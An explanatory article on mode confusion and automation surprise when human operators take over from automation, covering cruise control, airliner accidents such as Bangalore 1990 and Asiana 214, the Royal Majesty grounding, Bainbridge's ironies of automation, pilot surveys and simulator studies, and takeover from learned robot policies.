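# Mode confusion and automation surprises when humans take control from automation

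## What are mode confusion and automation surprise?

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about an automated machine's mode or behaviour. Automation surprise occurs when the operator notices the machine doing something unexpected. Both terms come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the research behind them concerns airliners, whose computers took over a large share of the flying during the 1980s. Drivers of partly automated cars and people who supervise robots face the same difficulty. The operator is whoever supervises the automation and may take control, such as a pilot, a driver, a safety driver in a test car, or a remote robot operator. Takeover is when control passes to the operator, and handback is when it returns to the automation. A wrong belief about the machine can have serious consequences at takeover, because the operator has to act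 on it at once.

### Two everyday examples

A universal remote control runs a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box with one set of buttons. In an example from Andre and Degani's *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (1997), a viewer presses "VCR", starts a film, and then presses "mute" when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because "mute" is a television command and the remote is still set to the video recorder. Nothing on the remote shows its current setting, so the viewer has to remember which device button they pressed last.

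Degani had a more dangerous experience with a car. One rainy night, in highway traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour, he set the cruise control to that speed. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit he had forgotten about the cruise control, and no light in the car showed that it was engaged. The exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill, and ended in a curve at a busy intersection. He took his foot off the accelerator to slow down. Just below 40 miles per hour the cruise control began driving the car again, and he lost control as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

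Andre and Degani mapped the system as five combinations of machine state and driver activity:

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls speed |
| 2 | On, no speed stored | Controls speed |
| 3 | On, speed stored | Controls speed |
| 4 | On, speed stored, engaged | Overrides with the accelerator |
| 5 | On, speed stored, engaged, active | Idle |

Pressing the accelerator at level 5 takes the car to level 4, and the car returns to level 5 by itself once its speed falls to the stored value. Every other change follows directly from something the driver does with a pedal or a button. The switches look the same at levels 2 and 4, so a driver who lifts off the accelerator cannot tell from the controls whether the car will coast or resume its stored speed. According to the analysis, this is true even for a driver who knows the system perfectly. The argument assumes that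 the design should not require drivers to remember what they pressed earlier, since a driver who did remember would know what the car was about to do. That assumption seems reasonable, because the driver may have pressed the button ten miles earlier.

### The terms, and how they come apart

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it behaves and how it interprets an input. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto define it as "the system's manner of behavior". They add that a complex machine has several subsystems, each with its own modes, so fully describing its status takes a vector with one entry per subsystem. For example, an autopilot with six vertical modes, five lateral modes and three engine thrust modes would have up to 90 combinations.

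A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. Pressing "mute" and lifting the foot from the accelerator were both mode errors. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that such an error requires both a user who loses track of the mode, or of what to do in it, and a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes.

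Mode awareness is knowing which mode the automation is in, what it is doing and what it will do next. A pilot can read the name of the active mode correctly and still not know that the aircraft is about to leave it. Pilots need a mental model, a working idea of how the automation behaves, to predict its behaviour from the mode name, and these models have gaps.

Mode confusion occurs when mode awareness fails, and it can last for some time before anybody notices. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how this usually happens in the cockpit. The crew come to misunderstand what the automation is set up to do. They generally discover the mistake not from their displays but when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little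 time to recover.

Mode confusion can also begin and end without any surprise. Degani became confused when he forgot that the cruise control was engaged, but this made no difference for the rest of the drive at 60. If he had touched the brake on the ramp, the cruise control would have disengaged and he would never have learned of his mistake. A mode error does not require confusion about the mode either. A viewer who knows that the remote is set to the video recorder may still press "mute" out of habit.

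Automation can also surprise an operator who has pressed nothing, if it makes an indirect mode change, meaning one that the operator did not directly select. Sarter and Woods see this as the main difference between older devices and advanced automation. With a simple device, lost mode awareness mattered only when the user did something. A system that carries out long sequences alone makes errors of omission possible, where the operator fails to step in. Every automation surprise implies some confusion beforehand, because behaviour that matches the operator's belief is not surprising.

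Writers have not always distinguished these terms. Andre and Degani call automation surprise an "ill-defined yet commonly used phrase", and a chapter in *Advances in Aviation Psychology* (2017) treats lack of mode awareness, mode confusion and automation surprise as different names for one class of problem. The distinctions are worth keeping, if only because the phenomena have to be measured differently. Researchers can learn about surprises by asking pilots, but to find confusion that nobody noticed, they have to compare what operators believe at a given moment with what the machine is doing.

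The definition of mode confusion places the mismatch in the operator's belief, which can make it sound like human error. Woods and Sarter reject both that reading and the opposite complaint of "over-automation", and describe the problem as a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still finds two divergent approaches in the literature, one built on a norm for individual cognition and one that treats making sense of a situation as work distributed across people and equipment. The cruise control example is evidence against blaming the individual alone, since even with perfect knowledge of the system, the driver could not have known which state it was in.

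Mode confusion often occurs together with overtrust, inattention and startle, but it is a separate problem. Overtrust is relying on automation for more than it can do, and a driver can overtrust a system while knowing exactly which mode it is in. Inattention is a failure to look, but a pilot who looks straight at the mode display can still misjudge what the aircraft will do next. Startle is the alarm that a sudden event sets off. Barshi, Degani and colleagues argue in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the resulting fear can reduce working memory just when a crew needs it.

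### Supervisory control, and what watching fails to teach

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, chooses modes and watches while a machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Airline pilots took on this role with the flight management system, a computer that can follow a programmed route from takeoff through landing. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways for pilots to change altitude in one such cockpit. Pilots have to know how each one works, when to use it, how to switch smoothly between them, and which one is active. They do much of this work during the busiest parts of a flight.

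Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic argument that supervisors do not learn a machine by watching it. She was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, where operators sat in control rooms while automation regulated the process. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Both jobs depend on abilities that operators gradually lose under this arrangement.

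Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may control the process like a beginner when taking over. An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output moves there smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it oscillating. Losing this skill also makes faults harder to diagnose, because when the process responds badly, operators who are out of practice cannot easily tell whether something is wrong with the plant or they misjudged the last control action.

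Knowledge of the process suffers in a similar way. In Bainbridge's account, people acquire it by acting and seeing what follows, and they do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need a short-lived kind of knowledge that she called working storage, a running picture of the current state of the process made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency does not have that time and must act on minimal information.

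Watching the automation more closely does little to help. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it weighs more variables than any human could, and does it faster. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the people monitoring automation cannot be unskilled, since they would not know what to look for and would be useless at takeover.

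Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, so it applies better to a cruising airliner than to a car in city traffic. Neither reservation undermines the central point that taking over well requires the knowledge and skill of someone already in control, and automation has taken away the operator's practice at being in control.

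### What an operator must know at takeover

Pilots express this difficulty in simple questions about the automation. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected workload and errors. Sarter and Woods report Wiener's quip, which was not based on a count, that the three most common questions on a highly automated flight deck are "what is it doing? why is it doing that? what will it do next?" They added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?", and used it to title the journal version of their paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Barshi and colleagues credit all four questions to Wiener and his co-author Curry, and write that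 pilots still ask questions of this type.

Mode confusion and automation surprises at takeover can be sorted by what the operator must know to act: what the automation was doing, what it was set to do next, and what it had already commanded.

"What it was doing" means the active mode and what the automation was controlling in that mode, such as speed but not steering. "What it intended" means the target or plan the software was working towards, including any mode change it was ready to make. On Degani's exit ramp, the cruise control was not affecting the car's speed, but he needed to know that it would hold 40 miles per hour once the car slowed to that speed.

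The automation's earlier commands are orders, already sent to engines, motors or control surfaces, whose effects persist or are still to come. Wiener's questions do not directly cover these commands, and operators can easily miss them. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting against it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. An operator who takes over at that point finds that the automation has already moved the controls a long way to compensate. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US design standard, covers much the same information in saying that a system should keep its user informed of its "operating mode, intent, function, and output".

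The crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 shows that an operator can take over a system whose current commands are harmless and still lack other information he needs. A function called MCAS, acting on false data from a faulty sensor, repeatedly moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The captain countered it each time with a thumb switch, through 21 activations, but never mentioned it. He then handed the controls to the first officer. Barshi and colleagues note that the aircraft was properly trimmed and flying at that point, but MCAS was still active and would move the stabilizer again. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The cockpit voice recording suggests that he did not know what the captain had been doing to keep the nose up. This handover was from one pilot to another, and the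 captain had never heard of MCAS, but he could have said that he kept having to trim the nose back up.

### Robots without a list of modes

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, typically through cameras and hand controllers. The same equipment lets a remote operator take over from a robot that normally works by itself. A growing number of robots run on a learned policy, a controller trained from data to map observations to actions. The data are often recordings of people teleoperating the robot. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot actions. Many of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. If a chunk holds 50 actions and the robot carries out 50 per second, almost a second of movement is still queued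 when an operator takes over just after a new chunk arrives, and the software must either discard it or let it run.

Engineers write each autopilot mode as a rule, name it, and specify when the aircraft enters and leaves it, so the manual can list the modes. Training produces a learned policy by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs resemble good behaviour in the data. Whatever inside the policy separates reaching for a cup from retrying a failed grasp has no name, entry condition or indicator light. The robot around the policy usually does have ordinary modes, such as autonomous, teleoperated and stopped, and an operator can confuse those just as a pilot can confuse autopilot modes. But the manual has no further modes to list within "autonomous". *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), which extends Bainbridge's argument to AI in general rather than to robots, counts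 difficulty in understanding the system and the opaqueness of its limits among the new problems.

Some of the three things an operator must know at takeover are therefore easier to find out than others. The queued action chunk is an explicit list of commands that software could display. The operator has to judge what the robot is doing by watching its movements. The robot's intention may not exist in any form a person could read, beyond the instruction it received and the second or so of movement in the queue.

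## How does automation come to be in a mode its operator did not expect?

Airline crews end up in autopilot modes they did not mean to choose, even when they have a manual that lists every mode. Often one of their own inputs had an effect they did not foresee. The automation can also change mode with no input at that moment, because it has reached a target, encountered a disturbance or lost a sensor.

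### Inputs whose effect depends on the mode

The effect of turning a knob on an autopilot panel depends on what the automation is doing at the time. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, several pilots entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would fly to it. They expected the aircraft to respond to the new number, as a human colleague would, but it carried on as before.

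An input to one subsystem can also change the mode of another. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s explanation of how an Aeromexico DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg in 1979. The captain dialled 320 knots into the autothrust panel and may also have pulled the knob, intentionally or not. Pulling it would have switched the autothrust, which sets engine power, to holding airspeed. The autopilot, which had been holding airspeed by raising and lowering the nose, would then have reverted to holding a fixed rate of climb. At high altitude the engines could not sustain that rate, and the autopilot kept raising the nose.

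Operators sometimes change the mode by accident. A DC-9 captain reported that his first officer had switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. Light turbulence masked the change, and the aircraft strayed about 300 feet. An accidental selection also began the fatal conflict between crew and autopilot at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994.

Operators can also mistake the mode when one display shows two kinds of value. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit where pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window, depending on the display mode. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same in that window as one of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots over the ground, 2.5 degrees is about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who intends that angle but enters it in vertical speed mode commands a descent four times as fast. In 1992 an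 A320 crashed near Strasbourg, France, after descending abnormally fast. The accident report, as Rosenkrans quotes it, attributes the descent to a crew who believed that the autopilot was in a different vertical mode.

Two pilots share these controls, and either can change a mode without the other's agreement. Sarter and Woods note that an input's effect may depend on earlier inputs, so each pilot has to keep track of what the other has done. Keeping track is hardest when two experienced pilots have developed different ways of using the system.

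### Changes that need no input at the time

Pilots arm a mode when they want it to engage later, once some condition is met. A typical display shows the engaged mode in green and the armed mode in white beneath it. Under US guidance, manufacturers should mark the change from armed to engaged with something more noticeable, such as a box that flashes for about ten seconds. The pilot may have armed the mode many minutes before it engages, and may be busy with something else when it does.

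Sometimes the operator expects a mode change that does not happen. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it had strayed far off course. Its pilots probably did not recognise that the Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, instead of changing to navigation mode, which follows the programmed route. Because the mode stays the same in such a case, there is no change on the display to catch the operator's eye.

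Automation also changes mode when it reaches a target. An aircraft climbing to a selected altitude enters a short capture phase as it approaches, then levels off and holds that altitude. Pilots want this and rely on it many times a day. But the capture phase is itself a mode, and the altitude knob works differently during it.

Disturbances can also put automation in a mode its operator did not expect. The captain of a Boeing 737 reported that turbulence from another aircraft's wake had switched his flight director, the display that guides a pilot's steering, out of the mode that follows a selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

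Protections automatically make changes to keep the machine out of an unsafe state. The A320's alpha floor protection, for example, applies full take-off thrust when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, whatever the pilots have selected. An operator who does not expect a protection may mistake its action for a fault. Operators may also count on a protection that the active mode does not provide. The captain of a Boeing 757 described descending in "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude without applying any height limits along the route. He told the first officer to pull up when the aircraft had descended to about 9,400 feet, just short of a point it had to cross at 10,000.

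### Bangalore, 1990

On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 crashed on a golf course short of the runway at Bangalore in clear weather, killing 92 people. The pilot flying, Fernandez, was on the first of ten check flights he needed to qualify as a captain, according to the accident summary in the FAA's *Airbus A320-231*. Gopujkar, the pilot checking him, sat in the right seat and worked the autopilot panel.

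Earlier in the approach, the autothrust was in speed mode, adjusting engine power to hold the target of 132 knots. In OPEN DESCENT mode, engine power stays at idle and the aircraft keeps its speed only by lowering its nose. If the pilot raises the nose in that mode to stay on the approach path, the aircraft will lose speed and the autothrust will not add power to compensate.

Sarter and Woods list three ways to enter OPEN DESCENT. A pilot could do it directly by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob also triggered it if the aircraft was in EXPEDITE mode. During the altitude capture phase, selecting a lower altitude was enough on its own. In their account, this phase began within 200 feet of the altitude already set, and Gopujkar must not have realised that the aircraft was within that range. He therefore had no reason to expect a mode change or look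 for one. They write that the crew discovered what had happened only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

The official inquiry, Bhat (1990), in *Report on the Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*, allows a closer look. These are its main events, some of whose timings remain in dispute by a second or two:

| Seconds before first impact | Event |
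|---|---|
| 38 | Altitude capture begins |
| 36 | Capture ends; Fernandez asks for a descent of 700 feet per minute |
| 35 | Flight recorder shows the autothrust leaving speed mode |
| 33 | Airspeed drops below the 132-knot target |
| 25 | Gopujkar remarks that they are in idle open descent |
| 21 to 17 | Fernandez switches off his flight director; Gopujkar's stays on |
| 11 | Gopujkar asks whether the autopilot is still on |
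| 10 | Last moment at which full thrust could have saved the aircraft |
| 7 | Airspeed reaches 106 knots; alpha floor triggers |

The recorder shows that the capture phase lasted only two seconds, as the aircraft descended from 3,358 to 3,326 feet. The altitude already set was probably between 3,270 and 3,300 feet, so the aircraft was less than 100 feet above it. This fits the idea that the altitude knob could change the mode only within a narrow window.

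The recorder did not store the panel's settings, however, so nobody knows what Gopujkar did with the knob, and Bhat concluded that the cause of the mode change could not be identified. One theory is that Gopujkar turned the wrong one of two neighbouring knobs and set an altitude of 700 feet instead of a descent rate of 700 feet per minute. A captain testified that he had made this mistake and had seen another pilot make it in a simulator. Airbus proposed that Gopujkar began turning the altitude setting up to 6,000 feet, the height for an abandoned landing, saw that this commanded a climb, and flicked the knob back too far.

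Airbus's evidence was a small rise in the thrust that the automation commanded at that moment, measured as a pressure ratio. Two airline captains advising Bhat objected that a climb command would have raised the ratio to about 1.28 at once, but it never exceeded 1.02. Another adviser replied that the system raises thrust gradually from idle. The captains also left open the remote possibility of a computer malfunction. The *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, reprints the findings with the government's replies, in which the government concludes that the wrong knob was the most probable cause. Both the wrong-knob theory and Airbus's theory involve selecting a lower altitude during capture, so the route Sarter and Woods describe remains the most likely, though they present it with more certainty than the evidence supports.

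The inquiry contradicts Sarter and Woods more plainly on the timing. Gopujkar said "you are descending on idle open descent ah, all this time" about 25 seconds before impact, not 10. For the next 15 seconds, pushing the thrust levers fully forward would have saved the aircraft. The accounts may differ because Sarter and Woods cite a 1990 article for the crash, not the inquiry.

Their account of the descent also needs correcting. They write that the automation had to descend at an excessive rate to hold its target speed without power, but according to the inquiry both autopilots were off. Fernandez was flying by hand and pulling the nose up to stay on the approach path. The autothrust kept the engines at idle, so nothing was holding the speed and the aircraft slowed.

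A better mode display might have given the crew ten more seconds, but Gopujkar had read the mode correctly and they still did not add power. Bhat found that they spent the time looking for the cause of the mode change. They were in effect asking Sarter and Woods's question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?", when they urgently needed to know what the mode was doing to their speed. Although they had named the mode, they lacked another part of mode awareness, which is knowing what the automation will do next.

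The pilots tried to leave the mode. The autothrust would have returned to speed mode if both flight directors had been off, but Fernandez switched off only his own. Gopujkar told him, "But you did not put off mine." Bhat thought one of them probably then tried the second switch and it failed to respond, while an adviser thought Gopujkar never pressed it. Either way, one flight director stayed on, and switching off the other had no effect on the engines.

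Alpha floor triggered seven seconds before impact. Its signal took about another second to pass through the computers, a delay Airbus had not published, and idling jet engines need several more seconds to build up power. Bhat suspected that pilots trusted this protection too much. The government rejected that finding, saying that training explained the system clearly.

### San Francisco, 2013

Airbus later changed the A320 so that its automation returns to speed mode if the aircraft gets too slow on final approach. The Boeing 777 had a comparable safeguard, but it did not work in every mode, and this gap contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The NTSB (2014) reconstructed the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*.

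The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster. The altitude selected on the panel was 3,000 feet, in case the landing had to be abandoned. The aircraft was already below that, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, Boeing's name for autothrust, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them.

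The pilot believed that the autothrottle would still control the speed. In many situations, an armed but inactive autothrottle on the 777 can engage by itself when the aircraft gets too slow, but not in HOLD. Airspeed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103, and the crew began to abandon the landing only when they were below 100 feet. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

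As at Bangalore, a pilot was flying by hand while the engines were at idle and the automation no longer controlled speed. His mistaken belief was a reasonable generalisation from how the system usually behaved, because a safeguard that works in almost every situation gives pilots little chance to discover the exception. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and the airline's training, as contributing factors.

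### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

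The failure had begun more than 30 hours earlier. In a letter on the accident, NTSB (1997) explains that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes after departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed since its last known location. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the mark or the change of mode. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position as if it were a measured one. It therefore stopped correcting for wind, current and sea, which pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest.

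The receiver's own small screen showed the change as the letters "DR", but the change did not affect anything the officers were using to steer. The autopilot appeared to be keeping the ship exactly on its track because it was comparing the track with a position that contained the same error.

Other sources could have exposed the mistake. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, gave the ship's true position when the crew finally plotted it. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that a depth alarm would have sounded as the ship crossed earlier shoals, but the crew had left it at the zero setting used in harbour. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead". According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, the second officer acknowledged the report but took no action.

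The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as a probable cause. A companion letter, NTSB (1997), adds that international standards were inadequate for training crews on such systems and for designing and testing them. Professional Mariner complains that this emphasis on automation almost entirely left out basic seamanship. The complaint has some merit because a routine comparison with Loran-C would have caught the error whatever the autopilot was doing. But officers make such comparisons less often after years of finding that the positions match, and plausible positions from the receiver give them no particular reason to check.

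### Why the wrong mode stays hidden

In each of these accidents, the wrong mode at first looked much like the right one. When the A320 left speed mode, its engines were already close to idle and its speed was slightly above target, so a pilot would have expected it to slow gently in either mode until its speed fell below 132 knots. The Royal Majesty's error grew by only about half a mile an hour. An operator can go longer without noticing a mode change when it makes little difference at first.

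Designers had also removed cues that once made such changes obvious. On the A320 the thrust levers stay still while the autothrust changes engine power, so pilots cannot see or feel the power drop through them. One pilot's sidestick does not move with the other's, so Gopujkar could not have felt Fernandez pulling back. Idle thrust on approach set off no warning, and the mode was displayed in green. The government referred most of these points to Airbus but noted that a conference of A320 operators had supported the fixed levers. The two captains advising Bhat could not imagine a pilot overlooking the low-speed markings. Yet neither Gopujkar nor Fernandez mentioned the speed while they were occupied with modes and switches, which suggests that even a clear display is little help to someone working on a different problem.

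Text on a mode display is even easier to miss. Boeing researchers quoted by Rosenkrans found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box highlights each one. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from their intended path.

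Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions were present on the Royal Majesty. At Bangalore, the automation was probably responding to an instruction, but one that Gopujkar did not know he had given.

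### Errors of omission

A ship or an aircraft keeps moving while its operator does nothing, and its automation continues whatever it was doing. An error of omission can therefore be as dangerous as a wrong command.

Bhat described the Bangalore crash as the result of what the pilots "did not do" during 25 seconds. On the Royal Majesty, leaving the autopilot alone after the cable failed was likewise enough to lead to the accident, without any wrong command from the officers.

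Omissions are harder to catch than wrong actions. A person who presses a button usually looks for the result, but nothing prompts a check when no one has pressed anything. An operator has to remember what should happen, and roughly when, to notice that an expected mode change has not happened. Barshi therefore asks for displays that show impending transitions and when the conditions for one are missing. Such a display might have shown the crew of flight 007 that navigation mode was not going to engage.

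Investigators know how the flight or voyage ended and can pick out the moment when someone should have stepped in. Woods and Sarter warn that hindsight makes these opportunities seem more obvious than they were to the crew. The warning applies better to the Royal Majesty, whose officers had a day of apparently normal sailing, than to the last 25 seconds at Bangalore, when Gopujkar had already said that the mode was wrong.

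## How often are pilots surprised by automation, and why?

Accident reports show how a crew can end up in the wrong mode, but not how often this happens, because most automation surprises end without an accident. Researchers have estimated the frequency mainly by asking pilots. To find the causes, they have also tested pilots in simulators, given them written problems and tracked their eyes.

### How often pilots report surprises

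Airline pilots experience about three automation surprises a year, according to a survey of 200 Dutch pilots in *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017). *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that the median respondent had 7,500 hours of experience and flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is very roughly one per hundred flights.

Fewer than 10 percent of these events put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one respondent reported damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that once every one to three years, a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex flight modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

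The questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so the答 responses include some very mild events. One pilot described programming a new approach while already on approach, after which the aircraft can turn back towards the starting point. The pilot understood why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Landman (2017) notes that surprise can occur without startle when an event develops slowly and poses no immediate threat.

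The estimate depends on pilots' memories and on who chose to respond. Pilots probably forget many minor surprises, while those who had a memorable one may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire. The estimate also leaves out mode confusion that pilots never noticed, so confusion may be considerably more common than surprise.

### Accident and incident figures

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), made up of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, gave the US Federal Aviation Administration a much larger collection of evidence. The group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports from pilots and air traffic staff. It also used data from trained observers who watched crews on 9,155 ordinary flights.

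Investigators had identified crew coordination problems in more than 60 percent of the accidents. Miscommunication between pilots and people outside the cockpit, mostly air traffic controllers, played a part in more than a quarter of them. In the voluntary reports, the main problem with pilots' inputs was programming and understanding the flight management system.

None of these percentages is a rate for airline flying in general. The working group selected events that involved the systems used to manage an aircraft's flight path, and it warned against reading its figures as frequencies. The observed flights come closer to a sample of normal operations, but an observer can notice an incorrect entry more easily than a pilot's mistaken belief about the automation.

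The working group also cites a Boeing survey of airline pilots around the world. In their first six months on their current aircraft type, 61 percent repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system, and only 25 percent said they had been adequately prepared. Most needed three months to a year of airline flying to become comfortable with the system. These answers concern difficulty with tasks rather than surprise, but they fit the Dutch finding that less experienced pilots have more surprises.

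### Testing what pilots know

Sarter and Woods tested pilots' understanding directly in their 1993 study. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around problems they had found earlier by surveying pilots and watching training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did. Sarter and Woods also asked questions during quiet periods, without stopping the simulation.

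The pilots handled routine work well. Changing the route, flying a holding pattern and setting up an approach each caused trouble for fewer than six of them. Unusual situations exposed much larger gaps in their knowledge.

One of these was aborting a takeoff, in which the pilot takes control of thrust from the autothrottle. At the start of the takeoff roll, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. Below 64 knots, it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle. At 64 knots, it enters a mode that leaves the levers where they are and lets the pilot move them.

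Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen said they would pull back the levers, apply reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. The other four said at once that they would disconnect it. Three of them could explain why, and the fourth thought it was just standard procedure.

When Sarter and Woods asked the other 16 whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised they had left out a step. The researchers concluded that these three understood the system but had not applied what they knew, and that the remaining 13, or 65 percent of the 20 pilots, did not understand how the autothrottle controls thrust during takeoff.

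The three pilots had what psychologists call inert knowledge, facts that a person can recite but does not use when they are needed. More classroom teaching of the same facts would not necessarily have helped them. Sarter and Woods argue that pilots need to learn such facts in the situations where they will use them, and that this training should include practice in moving between modes.

The pilots described the abort but did not perform it. Some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to do this. But a pilot with a hand already on the levers might well feel them move, so the 65 percent is a better measure of how many pilots lacked the knowledge than of how many would fail to abort.

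Sarter and Woods also asked pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to the approach path, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and seven more suggested some methods that would work and some that would not. Only three knew all three correct methods.

These results do not show how often such problems occur in service, because the researchers chose situations likely to reveal them. But they suggest that surveys can miss gaps in pilots' knowledge. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar methods without encountering a situation that would reveal such a gap.

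### Experience helps with use more than explanation

In a larger test, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain why properly working automation had behaved unexpectedly (*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*). They analysed 178 questionnaires, each covering three of five events. The table shows the percentage of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations.

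| Unexpected behaviour | Pilots explaining it correctly |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam that marks the line to the runway | 83% |
| During altitude capture, the aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | 49% |
| Just after takeoff, the aircraft does not turn to the selected heading | 48% |
| The aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
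| On a programmed descent, the aircraft misses altitude restrictions | 21% |

Almost all the pilots could explain the missed radio beam, which a pilot flying by hand might overshoot for the same reasons. The next two events depend on rules with no equivalent in manual flying. One of them involves altitude capture, as the Bangalore crash probably did. Pilots did worst on the last two events, which depend on calculations inside the flight management system that pilots cannot see.

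Success was not related to flying experience or the source of a pilot's automation training, even though captains averaged almost 11,000 hours and first officers about 2,400. Only eight pilots said they knew little about automation. The scores may somewhat understate the pilots' knowledge, because Mauro and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong and some events did not apply to the aircraft a pilot was flying.

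The simulator study suggests a way to reconcile this with the Dutch finding that experienced pilots have fewer surprises. Five of the six pilots still in training at least once entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience may teach pilots which steps work and which situations to avoid without teaching them how the automation works. That would prevent many surprises but would not help much in situations that were new to them.

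### Complacency or sensemaking?

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model starts with complacency. An operator trusts the automation too much, pays less attention to it and loses track of what it is doing. The tendency to complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts that trust, but even a single contradiction may reduce trust considerably.

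Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed a sensemaking model in 2016 in which people understand a situation through a frame, a working interpretation that guides what they expect and which information they look for. They are surprised when something no longer fits the frame, and then have to revise or replace it.

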